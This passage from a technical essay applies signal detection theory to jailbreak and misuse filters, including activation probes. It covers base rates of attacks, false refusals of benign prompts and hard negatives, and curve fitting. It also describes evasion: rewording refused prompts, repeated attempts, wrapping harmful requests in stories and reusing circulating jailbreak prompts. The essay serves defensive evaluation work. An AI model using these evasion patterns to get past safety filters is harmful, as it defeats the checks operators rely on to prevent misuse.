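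The other difference is that people who write jailbreaks can respond quickly to the filter. Axelsson expected skilled intruders to vary their techniques to avoid detection, but the calculation keeps the TPR fixed. Someone whose prompt is refused finds out within seconds, loses almost nothing and can try another wording. A TPR measured on last month's attacks is therefore likely to overstate the share of next month's attacks that the filter will catch.

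### How common are attacks?

An operator can estimate the number of refused benign prompts with only a rough idea of π. When attacks are rare, that number is close to the total number of prompts times the FPR. With a d′ of 4, the filter in the example flags 32,800 benign prompts a day if one prompt in 10,000 is an attack and 32,200 if 1.75% are. The base rate has a much larger effect on the ratio of benign prompts flagged to attacks caught. The filter flags 36 benign prompts for each attack it catches in the first case, but only one for every five attacks in the second.

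There seems to be no good published figure for the share of attacks in the traffic of a large commercial chatbot, so the one in 10,000 used here is an assumption. Existing figures come mostly from free public demonstrations and are much higher.

The 1.75% comes from *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which studied 10,166 opening prompts that people sent to a demonstration of Vicuna, an early open chatbot, in spring 2023. Software set aside many prompts that were very probably harmless, and four researchers labelled the rest. Of all 10,166 prompts, 7.10% were judged toxic, including the 1.75% that tried to trick the model. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that prompts sent to bigger services such as ChatGPT could better reflect the general public.

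*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren et al., 2024) collected about a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish them. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 6.05% of the users' messages as toxic. Of those, 88.51% were sexual, so about 0.7% of all messages were flagged purely for something else, such as violence or harassment. Most of these would be benign for a filter against cyberattacks or biological weapons. The base rate therefore depends on what the filter is meant to catch, and on the same service it is lower for a narrow filter than for a broad one.

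The software that produced these labels also makes errors. Zhao and colleagues ran a second classifier as well. At least one of the two flagged 10.46% of messages, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), another collection of a million conversations, found that 5% contained at least one message flagged by OpenAI's service, and warned that the service may miss many more. When Lin and colleagues tested OpenAI's service on their data, it caught only 11.7% of the prompts they had labelled toxic.

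The people who use such demonstrations are also unusual. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users probe and compare models and "front-load adversarial and explicit prompts". Even determined testers spend much of their time on other things. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) includes chats from hackers who gathered at the DEF CON conference to test language models. The researchers read a sample by hand and found that most conversations weren't jailbreak attempts.

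Surveys measure the share of users who have attempted a jailbreak, which can be far higher than the share of prompts that are attempts. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, questioned 906 British adults who used chatbots at least once a week. About a quarter had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had refused to give, often out of curiosity or for fun. If such users do this once in every 1,000 prompts and send as many prompts as everyone else, attempts make up one prompt in 4,000. Many of those would be harmless requests that the chatbot should have answered.

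Laboratories' reports on misuse don't supply the missing base rate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations by spies, criminals and propagandists, but it covers only the most notable and novel cases, which "aren't typical misuse". These cases give an idea of what the worst attacks look like, but not of their share of traffic.

### Estimating the base rate from the filter's own flags

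An operator can get an upper limit from the overall flag rate, the share of all prompts that the filter flags:

flag rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Neither term can be negative, so π × TPR can't exceed the flag rate. The system that Cunningham and colleagues ran on real traffic would have refused 0.05% of it, so if the system caught 90% of attacks, at most one exchange in 1,800 was an attack. If it caught only half of them, the limit would rise to one in 1,000. Both limits apply only to attacks involving the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers that the system was built to detect.

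The limit can be very loose. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so the number of biology flags mostly reflected how many people asked about biology. Retraining later cut those flags by about 85%, which lowered the limit by the same proportion, although there is no reason to think there were fewer attackers.

If the operator knows both error rates, it is tempting to solve the equation for π:

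π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This works poorly when attacks are rare, because nearly all flags are false and a tiny error in the FPR causes a large error in the estimate. In the example with a d′ of 4, the flag rate is 0.337% and the FPR is 0.328%. An operator who believed that the FPR was 0.319% would estimate twice the true number of attacks, and one who believed it was 0.337% would estimate that there were none.

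Checking prompts by hand is more reliable, but a random sample of all traffic is inefficient. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. In the same example, a random sample of 2,000 flagged prompts would contain about 53 attacks, which gives a precision of 2.7%. Multiplying this precision by the flag rate gives π × TPR, or 0.009% of all prompts, and dividing by a TPR of 90% gives a π of 0.01%. The weak point is the TPR, which has to come from a separate test. If the filter misses a kind of attack that the test also left out, the estimate of π will be too low, and checking the flagged prompts will not reveal the error.

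### Prompts, sessions and repeated attempts

The same filter can have very different error rates depending on what the operator counts. Suppose it has an FPR of 0.05% per prompt and a benign user sends 20 prompts in a session. If each prompt has an independent chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰ ≈ 1.0%

So a filter that interrupts one benign prompt in 2,000 interrupts one such session in 100. The rate rises with session length. The conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected averaged 2.5 user messages, and at that length the rate is only about 0.13%.

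Published figures often use different units. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. The next day, Fortune (2026) reported that a narrower restriction, on help with developing advanced language models, would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. If each session had 20 prompts and flags were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to 0.26% of prompts. The change of unit would then account for a factor of nearly 20 between the two figures, and the narrower subject would account for the rest.

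The base rate changes with the unit too. Ten million prompts make 500,000 sessions of 20. If the 1,000 attacks are spread over 1,000 sessions, 0.2% of sessions contain one. If 50 people each send 20 attacks in a single session, 0.01% do. Axelsson faced the same problem and fixed the size of an event at ten log entries, while noting that different kinds of intrusion would need different units.

For attacks, repetition works against the filter. A TPR of 95% per attempt leaves each attempt a 5% chance of getting past. If 20 attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

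1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Such an attacker would also set off about 19 flags, so an operator who counts flags per account has a good chance of noticing. A prompt that passes the filter may still fail, since the model can refuse it.

Both calculations are rough, because prompts from the same person aren't independent. A nursing student who asks about overdoses will probably ask several similar questions, and a filter that flags one is likely to flag others. The false flags then affect fewer people, but each of them gets more. If every affected session had five false flags, an FPR of 0.05% per prompt would affect 0.2% of 20-prompt sessions instead of 1%.

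Attempts by the same attacker are related, which can lower or raise the chance that one of them passes. A probe normally gives an identical prompt the same score every time, so resending it achieves nothing. If all 20 attempts were copies of one prompt, the chance that any of them passed would be 5%, the same as for one attempt. Small changes in wording may not help much more. But attackers also learn from their failures and reuse what works. Cunningham and colleagues report that people testing an earlier version of Anthropic's safeguards found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 queries, or one in about 53,000. Each could get answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions in the test. The chance of success was therefore tiny for most of the search and high once someone had found a method.

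Successful methods also spread from one attacker to another. *Do Anything Now* (2023) traced 803 accounts that had posted jailbreak prompts online. Most posted only once, but 28 kept posting them for more than 100 days. Zhao and colleagues found that many of the jailbreaks in their data were exact copies of prompts circulating online. The seven best known appeared 9,845 times, and 3,903 of these were uses of one prompt, Narotica, by 211 users. A filter that caught the other six and missed Narotica would have a TPR of 86% if a tester counted each prompt once, but 60% if the tester counted every use.

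## Testing whether the scores fit two equal bell curves

Most of the FPRs in the worked examples above were calculated by assuming two bell curves of equal width. An operator with labelled test prompts can check this assumption by measuring the TPR and FPR at several thresholds, converting both rates with z and plotting them against each other. If the assumption holds, the points should fall on a straight line with a slope of 1. If the slope is different, one class of scores is more spread out than the other, and at a strict threshold the filter may catch far more or far fewer attacks than you would expect from its AUC.

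### The z-ROC plot

The formula for d′ can be rearranged as

z(TPR) = d′ + z(FPR)

A z-ROC plot has z(FPR) on the horizontal axis and z(TPR) on the vertical axis. Under the textbook model, lowering the threshold by one standard deviation raises both values by 1, so the points form a line with a slope of 1 that crosses the vertical axis at d′. Calculating d′ at each threshold and checking whether it stays the same is a quick way to run the test without a plot. In the earlier example of twenty prompts, d′ stayed the same and the line from the strictest threshold to the loosest has a slope of exactly 1, but ten prompts of each class are too few to be strong evidence for the model.

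The scores can fail the test in two ways. If the points lie on a straight line with a different slope, two bell curves may still fit, but their widths differ. If the points bend away from a straight line, no pair of bell curves fits. Any two points lie on a straight line, so an operator needs at least three thresholds to see a bend, and preferably six or more, spread over the range of FPRs that matters.

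The z-ROC plot is a better test than a histogram of the raw scores. A probe that converts its scores to a range from 0 to 1 may push most of them towards the two ends, so the histogram looks nothing like a pair of bell curves. The conversion keeps the prompts in the same order, however, so it doesn't change the ROC curve or the z-ROC plot. The plot tests whether any rescaling that keeps the prompts in order would turn both sets of scores into bell curves. A d′ calculated from the means and standard deviations of the converted scores can therefore differ a good deal from one calculated from the TPR and FPR, and the one based on the rates is the safer guide to error rates.

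Passing the test doesn't prove that the scores follow bell curves. Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* that a rival theory of human memory also predicts a nearly straight line. In that theory, people sometimes recollect an item outright and otherwise go by how familiar it feels, so the scores for previously seen items are a mixture of two kinds. The scores for attacks could be a similar mixture if some attacks are blatant and others are hard to tell from ordinary requests.

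### When the curves have different widths

Keep the benign scores at a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but let the attack scores have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ. For a threshold t, z(FPR) is still −t. The threshold now lies (t − μ)/σ attack standard deviations above the attack mean, which gives

z(TPR) = (μ − t)/σ = μ/σ + (1/σ) × z(FPR)

This is a straight line with a slope of 1/σ, the width of the benign curve divided by the width of the attack curve. A slope below 1 means that attack scores are more spread out than benign ones. Converting back from z gives the ROC curve:

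TPR = Φ((μ + z(FPR))/σ)

The difference between a random attack score and a random benign score now has a mean of μ and a variance of 1 + σ², so

AUC = Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²))

With σ = 1, μ is d′ and all three formulas turn into the earlier ones.

Attack scores are likely to be more spread out than benign scores because attacks vary in strength, with some crude and others well disguised. *Imagery*, a paper on how mental images affect perception, explains that when a signal's strength varies from trial to trial, its variance adds to the variance of the noise. If the variation in attack strength had the same standard deviation as the benign scores, the attack curve would be √2, or about 1.4, times as wide as the benign curve, and the slope would be 0.71. In tests of human recognition memory, the slope averages about 0.8, according to Levi and colleagues, so the curve for remembered items is about 25%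 wider than the curve for new ones. But a probe is trained to separate attacks from benign prompts, and training could narrow either curve, so the slope has to be measured.

### Three filters with the same AUC

The table below compares three filters, all with an AUC of 0.983. The standard deviation of their attack scores is 0.5, 1 and 2 times that of their benign scores, so the attack mean μ has to be 2.37, 3 and 4.74, respectively, to give the same AUC.

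| Attack width (σ) | z-ROC slope | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | FPR to catch 90% | FPR to catch 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.5% | 54% | 4.2% | 11% |
| 1 | 1 | 46% | 75% | 4.3% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 80% | 89% | 1.5% | 46% |

If the operator may flag only one benign prompt in 1,000, the filter with wide attack scores catches more than ten times as many attacks as the narrow one. If the operator must catch 99% of attacks, the wide filter flags about four times as many benign prompts as the narrow one. With a wide attack curve, many attacks have very high scores, where there are almost no benign prompts, but a long tail of attacks has low scores, among the benign prompts. The AUC averages over both regions, so it doesn't distinguish the two filters.

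With unequal widths, d′ also depends on the threshold at which the operator measures it. For the wide filter, the formula z(TPR) − z(FPR) gives 3.9 at an FPR of 0.1% but only 2.4 at the threshold that catches 99% of attacks. For the narrow filter, it gives 1.7 and 3.5 at the same two points. Someone who measured one filter at both thresholds could mistake it for two filters of very different quality. Levi and colleagues argue that many findings in memory research are errors of this kind. Two groups with equally good memories can differ in d′ just because one says yes more readily. In earlier simulations, such false findings became more common as experiments grew larger, with rates as high as 100%.

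They recommend a measure called d_a, which takes the slope s into account:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × (z(TPR) − s × z(FPR))

The measure d_a is the distance between the two means divided by an average of the two standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, d_a stays the same at every threshold, which makes it better than d′ for comparing probes. But it carries the same information as the AUC and equals 3 for all three filters in the table. An operator needs both the slope and the height of the line to predict what a filter does at a particular threshold.

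### Why very low scores can be suspicious

Flagging every prompt above a threshold makes sense if a higher score always means that an attack is more likely. This holds when the likelihood ratio, the height of the attack curve at a given score divided by the height of the benign curve, rises with the score. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the filter that catches the most attacks for a given FPR flags the prompts with the highest likelihood ratios. Sacchetto and Gasparini (2018), in *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems*, therefore recommend drawing ROC curves from likelihood ratios instead of raw scores.

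If the two curves have equal widths, ranking prompts by score or by likelihood ratio gives the same order, because the ratio at a score of x is e^(d′x − d′²/2), which rises steadily with x. With unequal widths, the exponent also contains x², so the ratio changes direction at some point. Far enough from both centres in either direction, the wider curve is higher. If the attack scores have the wider curve, a prompt with an extremely low score is therefore more suspicious than one with an average score, and the best rule flags prompts above an upper threshold or below a lower one.

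This hardly matters for a good filter. In the wide example above, the attack curve is higher than the benign curve at scores above 1.9 and below −5.0, but only about one attack in two million scores below −5.0. It matters more for a weak probe. Suppose the attack scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, which gives an AUC of 0.67. The curves then cross at −1.8 and 1.2, and about 7.7% of attacks score below the lower crossing, compared with 3.2% of benign prompts. Attacks written in a cipher or an unusual format could conceivably score that low if they produce activations unlike those of any ordinary prompt.

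When the attack scores are the narrower set, a very high score can be weaker evidence of an attack than a somewhat lower one. In the narrow example, the likelihood ratio peaks at about 85, at a score of 3.2, and then falls. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, even a prompt that scores 3.2 has less than a 1% chance of being one. *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence* (2021) gives an example from medical testing in which the scores of sick people have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of healthy people have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If fewer than about 31% of the people tested are sick, declaring everyone healthy produces the fewest errors.

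*Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) notes that an ROC curve drawn from two bell curves gets flatter all the way from left to right only if their widths are equal. When it does, each extra attack caught comes with at least as many false positives as the last. If the attack scores are more spread out than the benign scores, the ROC curve gets steeper near the top right corner, where the filter already flags almost everything. If they are less spread out, this happens near the bottom left, where most operators want to run the filter.

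### Testing a probe on prompts with typos

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) published enough figures in *Latent Undertow* for a simple version of the test. They trained a linear probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using only the last token of the user's message. Their 168,440 prompts came from 29 public datasets, and about a third were malicious. They tested the probe on clean prompts and then on the same prompts with a few typing errors, such as a wrong letter in the last word or a full stop in place of a question mark. The altered prompts had an average of 3.3 changed characters.

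David and colleagues don't report d′, but their figures are enough to calculate it in three ways, from the AUC and from each of the two operating points:

| Prompts | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | d′ from AUC | d′ at 1% FPR | d′ at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9980 | 97.4% | 99.5% | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| With typos | 0.9925 | 85.4% | 96.7% | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Within each row the three values nearly agree, so the equal-width model fits this probe well between FPRs of 1% and 5%. The line through the two operating points has a slope of 0.93 for clean prompts and 1.15 for prompts with typos. Neither is far from 1. Rounding in the published TPRs alone could put the slope for clean prompts anywhere from 0.87 to 0.99.

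The fit appears slightly worse outside that range. A d′ of 4.2 or 4.3 should give an AUC of about 0.9986, slightly more than the 0.9980 that David and colleagues measured. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the AUC varied by only about 0.0001 between the five parts of their data. A few attacks with very low scores, or a few benign prompts with very high ones, would explain the gap without changing the rates between 1% and 5% much.

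The typos mostly reduce the separation between the classes, with d′ falling by about 0.8. The TPR of 85.4% already assumes that the operator has reset the threshold to keep the FPR at 1%. Based on the line through the two points, the operator would have to flag about 6% of benign prompts to catch 97.4% of attacks again. The share of attacks missed at an FPR of 1% rises from 2.6% to 14.6%, even though the AUC falls by only 0.0055.

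Having the probe read a later token made it less sensitive to typos. A typo strongly alters the activations at the mistyped token, but most of the effect fades within about ten tokens, and the original probe read a token close to the errors. David and colleagues added about 30 fixed tokens after the user's message and trained the probe to read the last of them. At an FPR of 1%, it then caught 99.26% of attacks without typos and 98.65% of attacks with them. If the widths are equal, those rates correspond to d′ values of 4.8 and 4.5. Training the original probe on prompts with typos helped less, raising its TPR on them from 85.4% to 93.8%.

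All these figures come from test prompts drawn from the same datasets as the training prompts, and the AUC was much lower on datasets that David and colleagues left out of training.

### A second probe and a different result

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested a more elaborate probe on Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. The probe is a small recurrent network, which updates a running memory at each token, and it looks for requests for harmful hacking and for the model's help with them. Alfano and colleagues published two operating points for each of three kinds of test. The d′ values and slopes again follow from their rates:

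| Unit scored | Stricter setting (TPR at FPR) | Looser setting (TPR at FPR) | d′ at each | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversations | 80.2% at 0.98% | 94.1% at 5.44% | 3.2, 3.2 | 0.98 |
| Parts of conversations | 65.0% at 1.59% | 93.1% at 10.83% | 2.5, 2.7 | 1.20 |
| Single requests | 67.6% at 2.00% | 78.7% at 5.73% | 2.5, 2.4 | 0.71 |

Whole conversations fit the textbook model almost perfectly, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The probe flags a conversation when any part of it crosses a threshold, so the result depends on the highest score in the conversation. Even if individual scores follow a bell curve, the highest of many does not. Alfano and colleagues also used separate thresholds for the user's requests and the model's replies, and chose new ones for each setting, so in the first two rows the two points may not lie on exactly the same ROC curve.

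The third row doesn't have this problem, because only the threshold for requests applies. Its slope suggests that scores for harmful requests are about 1.4 times as widely spread as those for benign ones. But the slope is quite uncertain, because the test had only 750 benign requests, of which the probe flagged 15 at the stricter setting and 43 at the looser one. The AUC of 0.962 implies a d′ of 2.5, in line with the other two.

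Alfano and colleagues also tested language models that read the same single requests and scored their harmfulness from 0 to 100. One of them, GLM-5.3 Flash, had an AUC of 0.957, slightly below the probe's. At its stricter setting it caught 62.2% of harmful requests and flagged two of the 750 benign ones. At its looser setting it caught 76.7% and flagged 25. The d′ is 3.1 at the first point, 2.6 at the second and 2.4 when calculated from the AUC, a steady decline that occurs when the attack curve is wider than the benign one. The slope is about 0.44. Two false positives are too few for an exact figure, but the other two language models showed the same decline, and all three did better than the probe over the range of FPRs below 10%. An operator who chose by AUC would have picked the probe, which was the worse choice for a strict threshold on this test.

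### Language models' confidence in their answers

The most thorough attempt to fit the unequal-width model to language models concerns a different task. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether language models are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered factual questions at seven temperatures, settings that control how randomly a model chooses words, giving 168,000 answers in total. Each answer's score was the average log-probability the model gave to its tokens. Correct answers stood in for attacks and wrong answers for benign prompts.

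The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature, so the scores of correct answers were more spread out than those of wrong ones. At the standard temperature of 1, it was between 0.54 and 0.63 for the two models trained to follow instructions and 0.78 or 0.84 for the third, which was not. Cacioli suggests that models encode some facts strongly and others only weakly, which spreads out the scores of correct answers, while wrong answers are best guesses whose scores cluster in the middle.

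Cacioli also estimated the ratio of the two widths by fitting the whole bell-curve model to the data at once. If the scores followed bell curves, this ratio should match the slope. For Llama-3-Instruct on one set of questions, the slope was 0.63 and the fitted ratio was 0.88. Cacioli takes such gaps as a sign that the scores don't quite follow bell curves, and describes the scores of the model without instruction training as closer to bell curves. But that model's results on the same questions seem inconsistent with this description. Its slope of 0.78 implies that scores for correct answers are more spread out than those for incorrect ones, while its fitted ratio of 1.17 implies they are less spread out.

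These results don't show that attack scores are more spread out than benign ones on a jailbreak probe. The scores came from the models' output probabilities, not a trained probe, and Cacioli estimates from a hand-checked sample that the grading software marked about 30% of correct answers as wrong. But the study is a good reason to measure the slope before relying on a single d′, and to treat the slope as provisional if two ways of estimating it disagree.

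### Predicting the tail from the middle

Tests usually give reliable rates at FPRs of 1% or 5%, while a large service may need an FPR of 0.01% or less. Extending a line through the measured points to estimate the TPR there can give a very inaccurate result if the operator assumes the wrong slope. For example, the narrow filter in the earlier table catches 98.5% of attacks at an FPR of 10%, which gives a d′ of 3.5. The equal-width model would then predict a TPR of 64% at an FPR of 0.1%, but the true TPR is 7.5%.

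Measuring the slope helps, but a small error in it causes larger errors in the predicted catch rate further from the measured points. For the Llama probe on prompts with typos, the equal-width model with the d′ of 3.5 measured at an FPR of 5% predicts that the filter would catch 41% of attacks at an FPR of 0.01%. The line through both measured points, which has a slope of 1.15, predicts 29%. Both fit the published figures about equally well, and both predictions rely on the scores following bell curves far beyond the last measurement.

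That assumption can fail without any sign of it in the middle of the range. Suppose a probe has a d′ of 4.2, much like the Llama probe on clean prompts, and its benign scores follow a bell curve with one exception. One benign prompt in 1,000 looks so much like an attack that it scores like one. An operator who doesn't know this sets thresholds by the textbook model:

| Predicted FPR | Actual FPR | TPR | d′ from actual rates |
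|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.09% | 99.5% | 4.2 |
| 1% | 1.10% | 97.0% | 4.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 86.7% | 4.0 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 68.5% | 3.6 |

At FPRs of 1% and 5%, the odd prompts add few false positives. At the threshold meant to give 0.01%, they make up most of the false positives, and the filter flags about eight times as many benign prompts as predicted. Raising the threshold until the actual FPR is 0.01% would let nine in ten of the odd prompts through. Since attacks have the same scores, the TPR would fall to about 10%.

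Labelling errors can produce the same pattern. If one test prompt in 1,000 is labelled benign but is really an attack, the measured rates are exactly those in the table, even though the filter's true FPR is as predicted. Alfano and colleagues read parts of harmful conversations that were labelled benign but flagged by their probe, and many seemed harmful. The z-ROC plot can't distinguish between the two explanations, so someone has to read the highest-scoring prompts labelled benign.

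Bends of this sort occur in real data. *Imagery* re-examines a z-ROC plot from an experiment on how forming a mental image affects the detection of faint signals. The plot was nearly straight at false alarm rates from 2% to 55%, but strongly curved between 0.5% and 2%. A researcher who measured only the straight part would have had no reason to suspect the curve.

For the Llama probe, then, the good fit at FPRs between 1% and 5% doesn't show whether the line also fits at 0.01%. David and colleagues had about 114,000 benign prompts, of which only about 11 would score above a threshold with that FPR, and the lowest rate they published is 1%. An operator can reasonably use a fitted line to estimate values between measured points. Below the lowest measured point, the line is a guess, and replacing it with a measurement takes far more benign prompts.

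## Testing on the right benign prompts and the right attacks

A probe's d′ depends on the benign prompts used to test it, as the averaging probe's results on hard negatives showed. It also depends on the attacks. An operator who tests a probe on benign prompts and attacks that are easy to tell apart will underestimate how many benign prompts it will refuse.

### One probe, several values of d′

Kramár and colleagues tested their Gemini probes for detecting cyberattack requests on many kinds of prompt. The figures given so far came from their simplest probes. For further experiments they selected a more elaborate probe, which computes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average as the prompt's score.

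Their ordinary traffic consisted of about 33,000 short coding prompts. They took the training prompts from a different Google product and set the threshold on prompts unrelated to coding, so the test already involved some change of population. Cybersecurity experts supplied both the hard negatives and the plain attacks. One hard negative was a request to explain how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax exploited a flaw in web software. One plain attack was a question about how to carry out an SQL injection, a way of breaking into databases.

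Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each plain attack as a story containing the harmful request. A rewrite can accidentally make a request harmless, which would make the probe look worse than it is. To guard against this, an automatic judge compared the answer to the rewritten prompt with the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original. A rewrite counted as a successful attack only if its answer was at least as harmful as the answer to the original.

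At one fixed threshold, the selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 6.71% of hard negatives. It caught 91.42% of plain attacks and 57.54% of rewritten ones. The formula z(TPR) − z(FPR) gives a d′ for each pair:

| | Plain attacks (TPR 91.42%) | Rewritten attacks (TPR 57.54%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts (FPR 0.7%) | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Hard negatives (FPR 6.71%) | 2.9 | 1.7 |

A developer could truthfully report a d′ of either 3.8 or 1.7 for this probe, depending on the test prompts. Under the textbook model, a threshold that catches 90% of plain attacks would refuse about 0.55% of ordinary prompts. A threshold that catches 90% of rewritten attacks would refuse about 8.6% of ordinary prompts and 34% of hard negatives.

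The values for hard negatives are the least certain. The published percentages fit a test set of only 149 hard negatives, of which the probe flagged ten. With so few, chance alone could put the d′ between hard negatives and plain attacks between about 2.5 and 3.2. The pattern appears again at a stricter setting, which Kramár and colleagues chose by giving missed attacks less weight. At that setting, the same type of probe flagged 0.21% of ordinary prompts and 2.01% of hard negatives, and caught 83.29% of plain attacks and 30.39% of rewritten ones. Measured against ordinary prompts, d′ is then 3.8 for plain attacks and 2.3 for rewritten ones. Against hard negatives, it is 3.0 and 1.5. The two settings may use different training runs of the probe, so this is only a rough check.

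Classifiers that read the text also make more errors on hard negatives. Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to act as a classifier, and it flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts but 14.09% of hard negatives, about twice the selected probe's rate.

The choice of attacks can reverse the ranking of two probes. Kramár and colleagues also applied published jailbreak tricks, such as adding a suffix to the prompt, to the plain attacks. The selected probe missed 2.41% of the resulting prompts, compared with 8.58% of the plain attacks, perhaps because the additions make a prompt more conspicuous. Another probe came from an early stage of a search by AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly has a language model rewrite programs and keeps the best ones. This probe missed 42.28% of the prompts with published tricks, far more than the selected probe. On the rewritten attacks, however, it missed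 28.07% and the selected probe missed 42.46%. A developer who tested on only one of these two kinds of attack would have preferred the probe that did worse on the other.

### A few hard negatives among ordinary prompts

Operators need to know how much hard negatives add to the total number of refusals. Let h be the share of benign prompts that are hard negatives. Then

FPR = (1 − h) × FPR on ordinary prompts + h × FPR on hard negatives

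Suppose ordinary prompts have a mean score of 0 and attacks a mean of 4, so d′ is 4. One benign prompt in 100 is a hard negative, and these have a mean of 2.5. All three groups have a standard deviation of 1. At a threshold of 3.5, the filter flags 0.023% of ordinary prompts but 15.9% of hard negatives, since the threshold is only one standard deviation above their mean. The overall FPR is 0.99 × 0.023% + 0.01 × 15.9%, or about 0.18%. At 10 million prompts a day, the filter would flag about 18,000 benign prompts. An estimate based only on ordinary prompts would be 2,300.

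| Threshold | Attacks caught | FPR predicted from ordinary prompts | Actual FPR | Hard negatives' share of false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 23% |
| 2.5 | 93.3% | 0.62% | 1.1% | 45% |
| 3.0 | 84.1% | 0.13% | 0.44% | 70% |
| 3.5 | 69.1% | 0.023% | 0.18% | 87% |
| 4.0 | 50.0% | 0.003% | 0.07% | 96% |

As the threshold rises, ordinary prompts drop out of the false positives much faster than hard negatives do. At a threshold of 2, the curve for ordinary prompts gives a fairly good estimate of the FPR. At a threshold of 4, the FPR is about 22 times higher than that curve predicts, and nearly every benign prompt that the filter flags is a hard negative.

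The selected Gemini probe has a fairly lenient threshold, so hard negatives would add few false positives to its total. If 1% of benign prompts were hard negatives and the rest resembled the ordinary test prompts, the hard negatives would account for about 9% of false positives. They would have to make up 9.5% of benign traffic to account for half. But a single FPR for the whole service doesn't show how much the rate differs between users. Someone who works in computer security and mostly sends hard negatives would have about one in 15 prompts flagged, compared with one in 140 for an ordinary programmer.

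A large enough random sample of the operator's own benign traffic gives the right overall FPR, because it contains hard negatives in the right proportion. In the example, 1,000 random benign prompts would include only about ten hard negatives, and a threshold of 3.5 would flag one or two, which is too few to estimate their FPR well. A separate set of hard negatives measures that rate far more precisely for the same number of prompts, and the formula above then combines it with the FPR on other benign prompts. The operator still has to estimate h, which depends on the service. A general chatbot might get very few questions about malware, while a training site for security staff might get almost only such questions.

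Testing on separate sets also reveals improvements that a test on ordinary prompts would miss. Suppose retraining lowers the hard negatives' mean from 2.5 to 1.5 and changes nothing else. At a threshold of 3.5, the overall FPR falls from 0.18% to 0.05%, but the FPR and d′ measured on ordinary prompts alone stay the same.

The share of attacks caught is likewise an average over different kinds of attack. If half of all attacks were plain and half rewritten, the selected Gemini probe would catch about 74%. If everyone who was refused then learned to put their requests inside a story, the share caught would fall to 58%, with the same probe and threshold.

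### Long prompts

Length can turn an ordinary prompt into a hard negative. A probe that takes the highest score along a prompt gives a long prompt more chances to cross the threshold. If a prompt contains n stretches of text and each has an independent probability p of crossing, the FPR is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This is the formula used earlier for the chance that at least one prompt in a session sets off the filter. If p is one in 100,000, a benign prompt with 100 stretches has a 0.1% chance of a false flag, and one with 100,000 stretches has a 63% chance. If the scores follow a bell curve, keeping the FPR at 1% requires a threshold 2.3 standard deviations above the benign mean for a single score, 3.7 for the highest of 100 scores and 4.8 for the highest of 10,000. The filter misses more attacks at the higher threshold unless their scores rise as well.

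Neighbouring stretches of text resemble each other, so their scores aren't independent and the effect is smaller than the formula suggests, but it can still be severe. Kramár and colleagues built long benign prompts by adding whole code repositories to ordinary coding requests. The prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. One of their probes, which adds up the highest token score from each of 20 scoring units, flagged 1.12% of short ordinary prompts and 82.14% of long ones. By the formula, the probe was as likely to flag one long prompt as to flag at least one of about 150 independent short ones.

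Averaging over the whole prompt avoids these false flags but, as the results for the plain averaging probe showed, it can miss nearly every attack buried in a long file. The table compares five probes on both problems:

| Probe | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest single token, 20 units | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0% |
| Weighted average over the whole prompt | 0.3% | 0% | 87.88% |
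| The same, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% |
| Highest ten-token average (selected probe) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 0.1% | 1.72% | 4.76% |

The last three largely avoid both problems. Training on long prompts worked well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The selected probe learned only from short prompts. It still takes a maximum, but of ten-token averages, so one odd token has less effect. In another comparison, Kramár and colleagues trained a type of probe with ten-token averages and 20 units. It flagged 1.0% of long ordinary prompts using those averages and 6.53% using the highest single-token scores.

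AlphaEvolve's final design also takes maximums over single tokens, so maximums don't always lead to mass refusals. However, the search used some long prompts to evaluate candidates, which gave it information that the selected probe's training lacked. Results for probes that use the highest single tokens also varied widely between training runs, so 82.14% may not be typical of the design.

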